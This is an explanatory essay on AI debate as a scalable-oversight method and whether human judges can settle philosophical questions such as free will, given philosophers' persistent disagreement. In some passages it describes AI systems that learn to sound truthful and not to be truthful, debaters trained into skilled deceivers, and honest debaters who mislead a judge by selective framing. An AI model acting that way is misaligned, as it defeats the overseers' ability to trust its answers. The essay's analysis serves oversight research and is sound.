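# Human judges in AI debate and philosophy's failure to converge

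## How AI debate works and what the human judge decides

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which one won. The judge is a person, or a model standing in for a person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. Methods for supervising AI systems on such tasks are called scalable oversight, and debate is one of several.

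Debate is needed because the usual ways of training a system on human wishes depend on a person who can recognise good work. If people can do a task themselves, the system can imitate them. If they cannot do it but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot learning a backflip, they can rate the system's attempts. Neither method works when the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of a system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

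Ratings do harm in such cases. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system rewarded by raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones learns to sound truthful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends this concern to AI systems that do safety research, where training pressure would leave mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy in which a second superhuman system looks for flaws in the first one's output and the two debate them.

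### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a game with five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. A suitable instruction would be: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The winner collects a reward at the loser's expense, and training makes each debater better at winning.

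The two debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, which is how the program AlphaZero learned Go. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. (Experimenters usually do assign one debater the wrong answer, to see whether that debater can win.) After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, so the verdicts matter mainly as a training signal. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a second model to judge most debates. That model learns to predict human verdicts, and the reward therefore still comes indirectly from human judgment.

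"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans towards Alice again. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can't find another statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

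This exchange leaves out most of what bears on the choice. A full case for Bali would cover beaches, cost, jet lag and much else, each with its own objections and replies, forming a tree far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through the tree. The debaters choose that path, and each has every reason to steer towards the weakest point in the other's case. If the case for Bali survives the best attack a strong opponent could find, the judge has some evidence that it would have survived the other attacks too.

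### The bet that lying is harder than refuting

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest, even if they don't value truth. If the claim fails, the same training produces skilled deceivers. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

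Proponents of debate offer a small game as a reason for hope. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. Each player may reveal a single pixel, which cannot be faked. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass the dog is playing in. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie forces Bob to tell another that fits the same picture, until they disagree about one pixel and Alice reveals it. When people at OpenAI played informally, the honest player usually won. This is weak evidence about AI debaters, because people find it hard to invent consistent lies quickly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) flags this difficulty as a possible artefact of the game.

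Irving and colleagues got firmer numbers from an experiment without people. They trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it identified 59.4 per cent of them correctly. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, the program picked the right one 88.9 per cent of the time. The debater arguing for the wrong digit had to name that digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the program's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent. In this game too, the debaters could select evidence but not forge it.

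### What the complexity result proves

The proposal's best-known argument comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H reads a question *q* and the debaters' statements, then outputs yes or no. H can settle a wider range of problems as the number of statements grows.

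| Statements before H decides | Condition for the answer "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(*q*) | P: H can solve the problem alone |
| One | there is an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) | NP: H can check a solution once it sees one |
| Two | there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P: the solution must survive every objection |
| Polynomially many | there is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂ … | PSPACE |

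"There is" and "for every" alternate as the debaters take turns, because Alice needs a statement that holds up against everything Bob might say next. A polynomial-time judge who rates a single system's answers can settle questions in NP. If the same kind of judge watches two debaters who play optimally, the judge can settle questions in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

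Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a claim without checking all of it. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. Bob asks how many are below 500. Alice says 95, which is true but commits her to 75 in the upper half, where there are really 73. Bob picks the upper half and asks Alice to split its count again. After about ten such halvings, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. If Alice had started with 168, Bob would have had no winning reply. Doubling the range adds only one round, so even a range too large for anyone to count through takes a manageable number of rounds.

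*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that, for essentially the same class of problems, the judge can decide without reading the whole exchange, by inspecting a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

### What the result assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues describe these arguments as analogies only, and H is very different from a person. In their model the judge is "limited but free of error". H may be slow and know little, but its final decision is always right. The theorem also lets us choose H to suit the problem, such as a program that tests primality when the question is about primes, but we can't tailor a human judge in this way. People arrive with opinions, and they are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Irving and colleagues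 consider a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and they leave open whether any reply would change the judge's mind. They also grant that one could reasonably expect debate to work for questions about cats and dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

Later theoretical work also discusses this assumption. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the person as an "oracle" that the procedure consults at the ends of lines of argument, and considers what to do when the oracle makes systematic errors. The post that introduces *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the assumptions a developer would have to make, meaning that human answers must reward correctness reliably enough over the questions that people actually judge.

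In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give a discouraging worst-case result about errors in the judge's verdicts. They treat debate as a learning problem in which the debaters must work out the judge's standard from the verdicts. For any number *d* above 1, they construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes if every verdict is sound, but on which *k* corrupted verdicts force on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, each bad label adds roughly one mistake in the long run. Lechner and colleagues add that the honest side may have a winning strategy that no training process can find.

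*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers a looser picture, in which debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. It would correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the errors of those below it. No theorem supports this intuition, and nobody knows which side of the threshold people fall on or whether that depends on the subject being debated.

### Verdict, convergence and accuracy

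Saying that a debate "settles" a question can refer to a verdict, convergence, or accuracy. A verdict is one judge's decision in one debate. Convergence is growing agreement on an answer across a community over time. Accuracy is whether the verdict is correct, and measuring it requires ground truth, an answer known independently of the debate.

Reaching a verdict, agreeing with other judges and being correct are three different things, as a coin toss shows. Suppose two debaters have seen how a coin landed, but the judge has not and the coin will never be uncovered. One debater argues for heads and the other for tails. Irving and colleagues mention this case as one that nobody can usefully debate, yet if the judge has to name a winner, every debate will produce a verdict. If a hundred judges hear a hundred such debates about the same toss, between equally skilled debaters, about half will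 say heads. Another hundred judges will split the same way, so the verdicts don't converge and are no more accurate than guesses. If the debater on the wrong side has a much more persuasive manner, the judges may converge on the false answer.

Even a correct verdict settles only the question put to the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater who says nothing false can still shape what the judge later believes about other matters by choosing which truths to present and how to frame them.

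Debate is meant for questions on which there is no other source of truth. If there were one, developers could train on it directly. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* concedes that without one, there is no way to measure whether the debate gave the correct answer. Researchers therefore test debate on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, and hope the results also hold for questions without known answers.

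### A hidden story and the problem of free will

Michael and colleagues tested debate with people in every role. The debaters had read a science-fiction story of several thousand words, and the judge had not. They argued over a hard comprehension question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked real quotations so the judge could rely on them. For comparison, other sessions used consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge asks questions. Judges reached the correct answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments and likewise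 found a gain from debate, but none from consultancy.

Because the debate in that experiment is about a story, a debater who misdescribes a scene risks having the other debater quote the scene. The experimenters can also look up the answer and count the judge's mistakes.

Alice and Bob might instead debate whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Alice argues that the two are compatible. Bob replies that if the distant past fixed what you did this morning, you could not have done otherwise. Alice says that "could have done otherwise" means only that you would have acted differently had you wanted to. Bob answers that the past fixed your wants as well. The judge must now decide whether Alice's sense of "could" is the one that matters for freedom, and neither debater can settle that by quoting a passage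 or revealing a pixel. Professional philosophers know these arguments well and still disagree about it.

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares mathematics and philosophy by how many rounds of argument a dispute needs. A mathematical dispute ends when someone produces a proof, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing gaps, but there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every philosophical problem. This matters because Irving and colleagues write that debate is not working if each new statement still changes the judge's view at the end. They do allow a debater to win by arguing that a question is too hard to resolve within the limit, which might be the honest course on free will. But the judge must then decide whether that claim is justified, and on a philosophical question this can be as contested as the question itself.

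In an AI debate about free will, a person judges arguments made by debaters cleverer than they are. Readers of philosophy have been in a similar position for centuries and still disagree. AI debaters might help if the disagreement was due to the writers, but it may have been due to the readers, and AI debate still relies on a human judge.

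## How far philosophers have failed to agree, and the explanations offered

Philosophers agree about some things, so anyone explaining their disagreement first has to say how large it is. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, states its extent precisely. He thinks philosophy obviously makes progress, but argues that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy", and he defines each part of that phrase.

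- Collective convergence is the rise in agreement, over some period, on whichever answer is dominant at the end of it.
- The big questions are those that philosophers counted as big at the start of the period. A question that still counts as big today is usually one that people still dispute, so today's list would hide past successes.
- Convergence is large if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved on their own big questions in the same period.
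- It must be convergence to the truth, because growing agreement on a false answer would be a step backwards.

To measure agreement, Chalmers suggests a version of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is how much pairs of people in the group disagree, and *D*ₑ is how much they would disagree by chance alone. Suppose a question has two possible answers and chance would make half of all pairs disagree. A large group that splits 50–50 scores 0, one that splits 70–30 scores 0.16, and one that splits 90–10 scores 0.64. A modest majority therefore scores only slightly above 0, and a group has to be nearly unanimous to score close to 1.

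The argument for the thesis has two premises:

1. Philosophers have not converged on their big questions as much as scientists have on theirs.
2. If philosophers have not converged that much, they have not converged that much on the truth.

The second premise, which Chalmers calls the bridging premise, could be false, though it sounds like a truism. If scientists had converged strongly on false theories while philosophers converged weakly on true ones, philosophy would be ahead. The premise holds if agreement among scientists is at least as likely to be correct as agreement among philosophers. Even if most scientific theories eventually turn out to be false, scientists can be right about a broad question while being wrong about the details. For example, people who thought that matter consists of atoms were right even if they had a poor theory of the atom.

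The first premise does most of the work, and it is an empirical claim about what philosophers believe.

### The 2009 PhilPapers Survey

In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers sent 30 questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. Most of these departments specialise in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in the English-speaking world. About 47 per cent of the philosophers replied. Each question offered two to four positions, and respondents could accept one, lean towards one, or give another answer, such as that the question was too ambiguous. The figures below include both those who accept a position and those who only lean towards it, so they make agreement look firmer than it is.

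| Question | Leading position | Rival positions | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world? | Non-sceptical realism (there is, and we can know about it): 82% | Scepticism 5%, idealism 4% | 9% |
| Is there a god? | Atheism: 73% | Theism 15% | 13% |
| Do we have free will? | Compatibilism (yes, and determinism would not rule it out): 59% | Libertarianism (yes, but determinism would rule it out) 14%, no free will 12% | 15% |
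| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism: 57% | Non-physicalism 27% | 16% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Moral realism: 56% | Moral anti-realism 28% | 16% |
| What makes actions right? | Deontology (duties and rules): 26% | Consequentialism (outcomes) 24%, virtue ethics (good character) 18% | 32% |

Across the 30 questions, only realism about the external world attracted more than 80 per cent support. On 23 questions, the leading position had less than 60 per cent. Chalmers adds that even the agreement on realism is somewhat misleading, since the bigger question is arguably how we know about the external world.

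Moral realists outnumbered anti-realists two to one, but that lead amounts to only about 0.11 on the measure above if we exclude other answers. Philosophers are even more divided about which moral theory is correct, so researchers have no expert consensus against which to check the verdicts of AI debates about ethics.

A survey from one year shows how much people disagree, but not whether they are converging. Measuring convergence directly would take similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, along with matching surveys of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, but nobody ran them. Chalmers predicts that they would have shown much less convergence in philosophy than in the other fields, and offers one partial comparison in their place.

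### Hilbert's problems and Russell's problems

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 open problems. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, a short introduction to questions such as whether matter exists and what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more, while philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems and had come close on almost none.

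Hilbert's list stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Status | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved, and mathematicians accept the solution | 3, 7, 10, 11, 14, 17, 18, 19, 21 |
| Solved in part | 6, 8 |
| Important results exist, but mathematicians disagree about whether they answer the question | 1, 2, 5, 13, 15 |
| Open, with partial results | 9, 12, 16, 20, 22 |
| Too vague for anyone to call solved | 4, 23 |

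The biggest recent change is in the eighth problem, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI model, to write 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day two independent groups of Lean experts declared "full confidence" in it, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The number of completely solved problems is still nine, because the eighth also includes Goldbach's conjecture and the question of whether there are infinitely many twin primes, and both are still open.

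Mathematicians agreed that this proof was correct before any of them understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Mathematicians could agree so quickly because they already agreed on what counts as a proof, and a machine could check that this was one. Philosophers have no comparable procedure for checking an argument about free will.

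Some of Hilbert's problems are still disputed in a way that looks more like philosophy. The first is whether there is an infinite set larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove that such a set exists. Mathematicians accept this result but disagree about whether it answers Hilbert's question or shows that they need new axioms.

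The comparison is a little unfair to philosophy. Hilbert deliberately chose problems that were mostly definite enough to have a recognisable solution, whereas Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had already lasted for centuries. Lists chosen in these ways would differ even if philosophers and mathematicians were equally good at their work. Still, it is hard to think of a list of 23 big philosophical questions from 1900 on which nine now have answers nearly everyone accepts.

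### Why philosophical arguments rarely compel agreement

Chalmers begins his explanation with decisive arguments, which use only consensus premises and consensus steps of inference. A consensus premise is one that the community treats as undeniable, or at least as impossible to deny without giving up a great deal. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations, and both often reach surprising conclusions by decisive arguments. Philosophers rarely do, because an argument for a strong philosophical conclusion nearly always contains a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much.

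Alice rejected such a premise in the free will debate by giving "could have done otherwise" a weaker meaning than Bob did. Bob may find this reading strained, but Alice can accept it. A mathematician who rejected an axiom of arithmetic to avoid a theorem, by contrast, would lose the audience's support.

Exchanges like this do eliminate crude versions of a position, but its defenders then build more sophisticated ones. A utilitarian who faces a counterexample may move to a two-level theory, in which people should usually follow ordinary moral rules instead of calculating consequences. Chalmers concludes that argument typically leads to "sophisticated disagreement" and rarely eliminates a whole position such as dualism or compatibilism.

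Decisive arguments are easier to find for negative conclusions. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time, but most philosophers deny that this is knowledge. Cases like this, which Edmund Gettier made famous, convinced nearly all philosophers that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, but they still disagree about what it is. Chalmers asked philosophers in an informal internet survey for arguments that almost everyone in the field regards as establishing their conclusions. Most of the suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views, and hardly any gave a positive answer to a big question.

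Over the past century philosophers have drawn on formal logic, the analysis of language, experimental studies of people's intuitions, and neuroscience, but these methods have not brought them much closer to agreement. A finding from neuroscience supports a conclusion about free will or consciousness only with a further premise connecting the two, and that premise is often as controversial as the conclusion. This precedent gives some reason to doubt that AI debaters will settle such questions by finding more evidence.

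An argument with a deniable premise can still persuade people who have not made up their minds. Chalmers has the impression that he and Andy Clark won more people over to the extended mind thesis, on which a notebook can be part of someone's mind, than he did with his arguments against physicalism. Many people already had firm views about physicalism, while few had them about the extended mind. This is one philosopher's impression of his own career, but it suggests that agreement depends partly on how firm the audience's views already are.

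### Seven explanations

Chalmers considers seven explanations for the weakness of philosophical arguments, that is, for why philosophers can't find premises that everyone accepts. He thinks that all seven may be partly right. They differ in whether they attribute the failure to the profession, the questions, the arguments or the readers.

**Disciplinary speciation** explains the lack of agreement by how the profession draws its borders. When people find a reliable method for answering a philosophical question, the question moves into a new discipline, as happened with physics, psychology and linguistics. Philosophy keeps the questions that still lack such a method, so it looks worse than it is. But psychology became a science without solving the mind–body problem, and linguistics left the deepest questions about meaning open. Speciation therefore explains why philosophy as a whole contains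 so many unresolved questions, but not why these particular ones stayed unresolved.

**Sociological explanations** also attribute the disagreement to the profession. For example, W. V. Quine's influence over colleagues and graduate students helped make the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths unpopular for decades. Philosophers may also get more rewards than scientists for disagreeing. But scientists have careers, rivals and powerful teachers too, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such factors alone explain the difference between the human genome project and the mind–body problem.

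According to **anti-realism**, philosophers fail to converge on some questions because those questions have no objective answer. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view about ethics, but it doesn't explain why philosophers can't agree about whether moral realism is true.

The **distance from data** explanation also attributes the disagreement to the questions themselves. Philosophical claims are far removed from anything we can observe, so observations provide little evidence for or against them. But the same is true of claims about the distant past or very small particles, and scientists agree about many of those. Mathematicians do without observations by relying on axioms and intuitions, so we still need to explain why philosophers have nothing equally good. Chalmers therefore thinks this explanation mostly restates the problem.

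**Verbal disputes** are a fault in the arguments. The two sides use a word differently, and what each says is true in its own sense of the word. Chalmers thinks many debates about free will are partly verbal, and Alice and Bob's disagreement over "could" may be an example. Clearing up the words would then be real progress, though it often leaves a substantive dispute. He finds the diagnosis quite implausible for the mind–body problem and for many questions about how we ought to live.

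According to **psychological explanations**, some flaw in human reasoning may keep both readers and writers of philosophy from recognising philosophical truths, even when they are shown a good argument. The **evolutionary explanation** for such a flaw is that our ancestors gained no advantage from being good at philosophy. But they also gained none from being good at abstract mathematics, which people can do.

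The comparison with mathematics shows that blaming readers isn't enough. The same kind of mind reaches agreement about prime numbers but not about free will, so something about the philosophical questions must also be distinctive. Chalmers describes the explanation we need as a lock and a key: an account of what makes philosophical questions unusual, and an account of why human psychology or society fits them badly. He doesn't have either account. He allows that the questions might be hard for any reasoner, but finds a mismatch with human minds more plausible.

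Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen both think that people are not clever enough to answer the big philosophical questions. Van Inwagen, who also holds that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis succeeds, argues that we are probably below the necessary level of intelligence. If we were far above it, he reasons, we would have answered the questions already, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were only just above it. Chalmers replies that we already seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of questions in science and mathematics, so the coincidence would be less remarkable.

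Chalmers suggests that if McGinn and van Inwagen are right, people might build artificial minds that could answer the philosophical questions humans cannot. AI debate would also require human judges to recognise the right answers, even though they could not find them themselves.

### How much agreement there is

Some philosophers think this picture is too pessimistic. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, notes that the extent of the disagreement is itself controversial, and contrasts the many who find it significant with Herman Cappelen and Daniel Stoljar, who both call their outlook optimistic.

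An optimist can point out that physics was once part of philosophy, so philosophers should get some credit for what physicists have settled. Chalmers answers that we can measure progress from 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy. Psychology, logic, linguistics and economics separated later, but in his view the questions they resolved were a small fraction of the big questions of the time.

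A better reply is that philosophers settled some questions so thoroughly that people stopped noticing them. Hardly any philosopher now defends certain versions of idealism that once had serious support, or argues that some people are born with a lower moral status than others. A list of famous unsolved problems leaves out such cases. Chalmers accepts that some questions have been settled, and adds that agreement about equality may reflect a change in society as a whole more than a discovery by philosophers. He maintains that the sciences have settled a higher proportion of their questions. Without the historical surveys, his claim is a judgment, and an optimist could reasonably disagree.

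Optimists could also point out that scientists have big open questions, such as how life began or how to interpret quantum mechanics. But the thesis compares philosophy with science, and it requires only that scientists have agreed on a substantial share of their big questions, which they have.

The thesis is compatible with much of what optimists value. Philosophers may have converged a little. Chalmers guesses that, if the trends are towards the truth, 10 to 20 per cent more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809. An individual or a small school may have found the right answers without persuading anyone else. Philosophers also collectively know a great deal about smaller matters, such as which theories fail and what a person who accepts one view must also accept.

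On this account, philosophers lack collective knowledge of the answers. One person can know something that many experts deny, but a community that is seriously divided over a question can't be said to know the answer. This matters for AI debate because a judge might come to know the correct answer to a philosophical question by hearing a good argument for it, but other people would still have no obvious way to tell that judge from one who had been persuaded of something false.

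### Whether philosophers should want to agree

Helton questions the assumption that philosophers should aim for agreement, and asks us to imagine two communities, each as large and long-lived as we like. In the first, almost everyone agrees on the big questions. They might all accept that free will is compatible with determinism, and argue only about why. In the second, people defend every conceivable position, and a new generation overturns any consensus that forms. Both communities produce many books and hold many conferences.

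To Helton, the first community seems to have gone wrong somewhere, while the second might be ideal. She has this impression even if we stipulate that people in the first community think freely, without fear of dissenting, and reached their views through compelling arguments. She also doesn't think it reflects a mere preference for the familiar, since many philosophers are embarrassed by how much they disagree and wish things were different.

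Helton offers a second argument for readers who do not share this reaction. Even they should find it hard to imagine how a huge community could reach lasting agreement on the big questions using methods like our present ones. More skilful use of those methods has often produced more positions to disagree about. For example, when philosophers writing about the nature of truth began to reflect on the aims of their debate, they added the new view that several existing theories are correct.

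She concludes that either the anti-convergence thesis or what she calls philosophical primitivism must be true. The anti-convergence thesis holds that, in at least some areas of philosophy, a large and lasting community that agrees on the core questions is defective in some way. Philosophical primitivism holds that our current methods are so unsuited to philosophy that no amount of skill in using them would produce success. Anyone who thinks an ideal community would agree must therefore accept that present-day philosophy is like science before the scientific method.

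The second route relies heavily on our failure to imagine how philosophers could come to agree. Their record is good reason to doubt that present methods will soon produce agreement, but it is weaker evidence that those methods never could. A few years ago, few mathematicians could have imagined how the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, yet an AI system proved it within the standards of proof they already had.

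Helton also disputes Chalmers's argument that most analytic philosophers put forward claims as true and want to find the truth. Helton says that some describe their aims differently. Robert Nozick, for example, did not think it important to believe the explanations in his own book. Philosophers may instead be trying to understand how different views fit together, and a community could do that very well without ever agreeing.

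This defence works better for metaphysics than for questions people have to act on. Helton notes that many applied ethicists want their readers to agree with them. Similarly, developers who used AI debate to decide how a system should treat people would benefit from a richer understanding of the rival moral theories, but they would still have to choose what to train the system to do.

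## The argument that debate leaves the same human bottleneck in place

Anyone who expects AI debate to settle questions like free will has to answer an objection with four premises.

1. Philosophy already consists of opposing arguments put before human readers.
2. Those readers have not come to agree on the big questions.
3. The main reason is how readers weigh arguments. They are not short of arguments, and putting the arguments in a better order would not change their minds.
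4. In AI debate, human readers still do the weighing.

The conclusion is that AI debate will not settle these questions either. Settling a question here means bringing about convergence, not just reaching a verdict.

The best supported of these claims is that philosophers lack agreement. Van Inwagen (2012) writes that they "do not agree about anything to speak of". Chalmers's thesis is milder, but it is enough for the objection. The claim that readers are to blame for the lack of agreement is much more controversial.

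### Two philosophers who know the same arguments

The best evidence that human readers are the bottleneck comes from disputes in which nobody is missing an argument. Van Inwagen's example is his disagreement with David Lewis, one of the leading metaphysicians of the twentieth century, over the consequence argument. This is a careful version of Bob's case that determinism rules out free will, and it adds that we are not responsible for the laws of nature or the distant past. *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement* (Daly 2016) describes Lewis as following every step of this argument, missing none of its distinctions, and rejecting it. A clearer statement would have made no difference to him. If two people understand the same arguments and reach opposite conclusions, they are presumably giving those arguments different weight.

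Van Inwagen once suggested another possibility, that he had an insight Lewis lacked but could not put it into words. Daly finds this hard to believe, since Lewis had at least as good a claim to insight. Such an insight would not help AI debate anyway, because a debater can't pass on evidence that nobody can state.

Van Inwagen has also wondered where such differences come from. He lists his genes, what his parents taught him, where he went to graduate school, and conversations he had because he turned right instead of left at a conference reception. Daly objects that nearly all our beliefs depend on such things, since someone who grew up in North Korea would have different views about history and science too. But a geologist's upbringing matters less once the geologist has measurements. The objection to AI debate requires only that philosophical arguments rarely have that effect.

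Poor organisation can't explain every case either. In 1979 William Rowe argued that apparently pointless suffering, such as the slow death of a fawn in a forest fire, is evidence against the existence of God. Daly observes that the philosophers who have since debated this argument mostly agree on what the terms mean and dispute only a few points: whether such suffering is good evidence, whether we are in a position to tell, and whether anything cancels that evidence. Their exchange is already close to a well-run debate, and after almost four decades they still disagreed.

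Daly also assumes that if Lewis had been both cleverer than other philosophers and right, he should have been able to show them the flaw in the consequence argument in steps they could follow and accept. This resembles the assumption behind AI debate. Lewis published his diagnosis in 1981, and many readers understood it without being convinced, which Daly takes as some reason to think that Lewis was wrong. But the consequence argument is either sound or unsound, so one camp is right about it. That camp includes very able philosophers who have had decades to explain the other side's mistake and have not succeeded. At least on this question, being clever and right has not been enough to persuade other experts, let alone a weaker judge.

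### Van Inwagen's test for a successful argument

Van Inwagen draws a general conclusion from such disputes, using a test for when a philosophical argument succeeds. According to *Philosophical success* (Hanna 2014), van Inwagen first rejected two stricter tests, on which an argument must convince every sane, rational person or convert an ideal opponent. He thought no philosophical argument could do either. On the test he adopted, an argument for a claim succeeds if and only if an ideal proponent could use it to convert an audience of ideal agnostics while an ideal opponent does everything rational to prevent this.

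van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, imagines such a debate between two characters called Atheist and Theist. Atheist argues that an all-powerful and morally perfect being would not allow evil, that evil exists, and that there is therefore no God. The agnostics badly want to know whether this is right and don't care which way the answer goes. They also accept that they may leave the hall still undecided. Neither debater is trying to convert the other, so Atheist can use a premise that Theist rejects, as long as the agnostics would accept it.

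Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* sets out the ideal conditions. Everyone in the room has the highest possible intelligence and philosophical skill, is intellectually honest, and has unlimited time and patience. The agnostics come from our time and culture and share its common beliefs, some of which may be false, so a successful argument can have a false conclusion. Van Inwagen allows that an argument for the infinity of space might have convinced an eighteenth-century audience but would fail today, when many scientists think that space could be finite.

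Theist has the easier job because he doesn't have to prove that God exists or know why God allows evil. He can offer a "defence", a story that may well be true if God exists and in which God has good reasons for allowing evil. Van Inwagen compares this to defending Clarissa, a single mother who left two young children alone in her flat late at night. Her friend doesn't know why she did it, but suggests that one of them was ill and that Clarissa, who has no phone or car, went for help. If this is a real possibility, her absence doesn't prove that she is a bad mother. Likewise, if the agnostics see no reason to rule out Theist's story, they stay agnostic and Atheist's argument fails.

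According to van Inwagen, every well-known argument for a substantive philosophical thesis fails in this way. Nobody can hold the ideal debate, so he relies on real debates, which he thinks have come close enough to it. In Hu's account, van Inwagen reasons that if a well-known argument could convert the ideal agnostics, its conclusion would probably have more support among philosophers than any substantive thesis now has.

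If this is right, it is a problem for AI debate, but it does not show that human readers are the bottleneck. The ideal agnostics never get tired, lose track of the argument or favour a side. If even they would remain undecided, a perfect judge would not settle the question either, at least with the arguments philosophers have now.

### How the ideal debate compares with AI debate

| | Published philosophy | Van Inwagen's ideal debate | AI debate |
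|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Philosophers, mostly defending their own views | An ideal proponent and an ideal opponent | Two AI systems, trained to win |
| Replies | Often take years, and may never come | The opponent answers every point | The debaters answer in turn |
| Length | Decades or centuries | As long as it takes | A fixed number of short statements |
| Audience | Mainly other philosophers, many already committed | Neutral agnostics of the highest intelligence | A person, or a model that predicts human verdicts |
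| Outcome | Readers accept the conclusion, reject it or stay undecided | The agnostics convert or stay undecided | The judge normally names a winner |

AI systems could come much closer than people to the ideal debaters. They could know the whole literature and answer every objection at once. In *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success*, Alexander also finds a problem in van Inwagen's set-up. If two ideally rational debaters have heard all of each other's arguments, and those arguments should leave a neutral listener undecided, it is hard to see why the debaters still believe opposite things. AI debaters avoid this problem because they don't have to believe what they argue for.

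Better debaters do not make the judge more intelligent or patient. Developers could choose judges who have no view on the question and train them to follow arguments, but these judges would still be people with limited time, and the cap on statements takes AI debate further from the ideal. Unlike a debate before ideal agnostics, though, AI debate can take place, and researchers can repeat it with different judges. *Being, Freedom, and Method*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of essays on van Inwagen's work, suggests that perhaps only God could know what an ideal audience would conclude. Theists and atheists tend to predict different results.

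### How much proof the audience should demand

Whether the agnostics convert depends on how much proof they require, and Hanna points out that van Inwagen never says exactly how much. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Preponderance of the evidence:** the conclusion is more likely true than not.
- **Clear and convincing evidence:** the conclusion is substantially more likely true than not.
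- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** given the evidence, no reasonable person could doubt the conclusion.

Van Inwagen repeatedly compares the agnostics to a criminal jury, which suggests the strictest of these standards. Hanna thinks the comparison is misleading. A criminal jury demands so much proof because its verdict makes someone criminally liable, whereas the agnostics are only deciding what to believe. If the consequence argument led them to think its conclusion was 70 per cent likely, it would be odd to say that the argument had achieved nothing, even though a jury would have to acquit a defendant on evidence of that strength.

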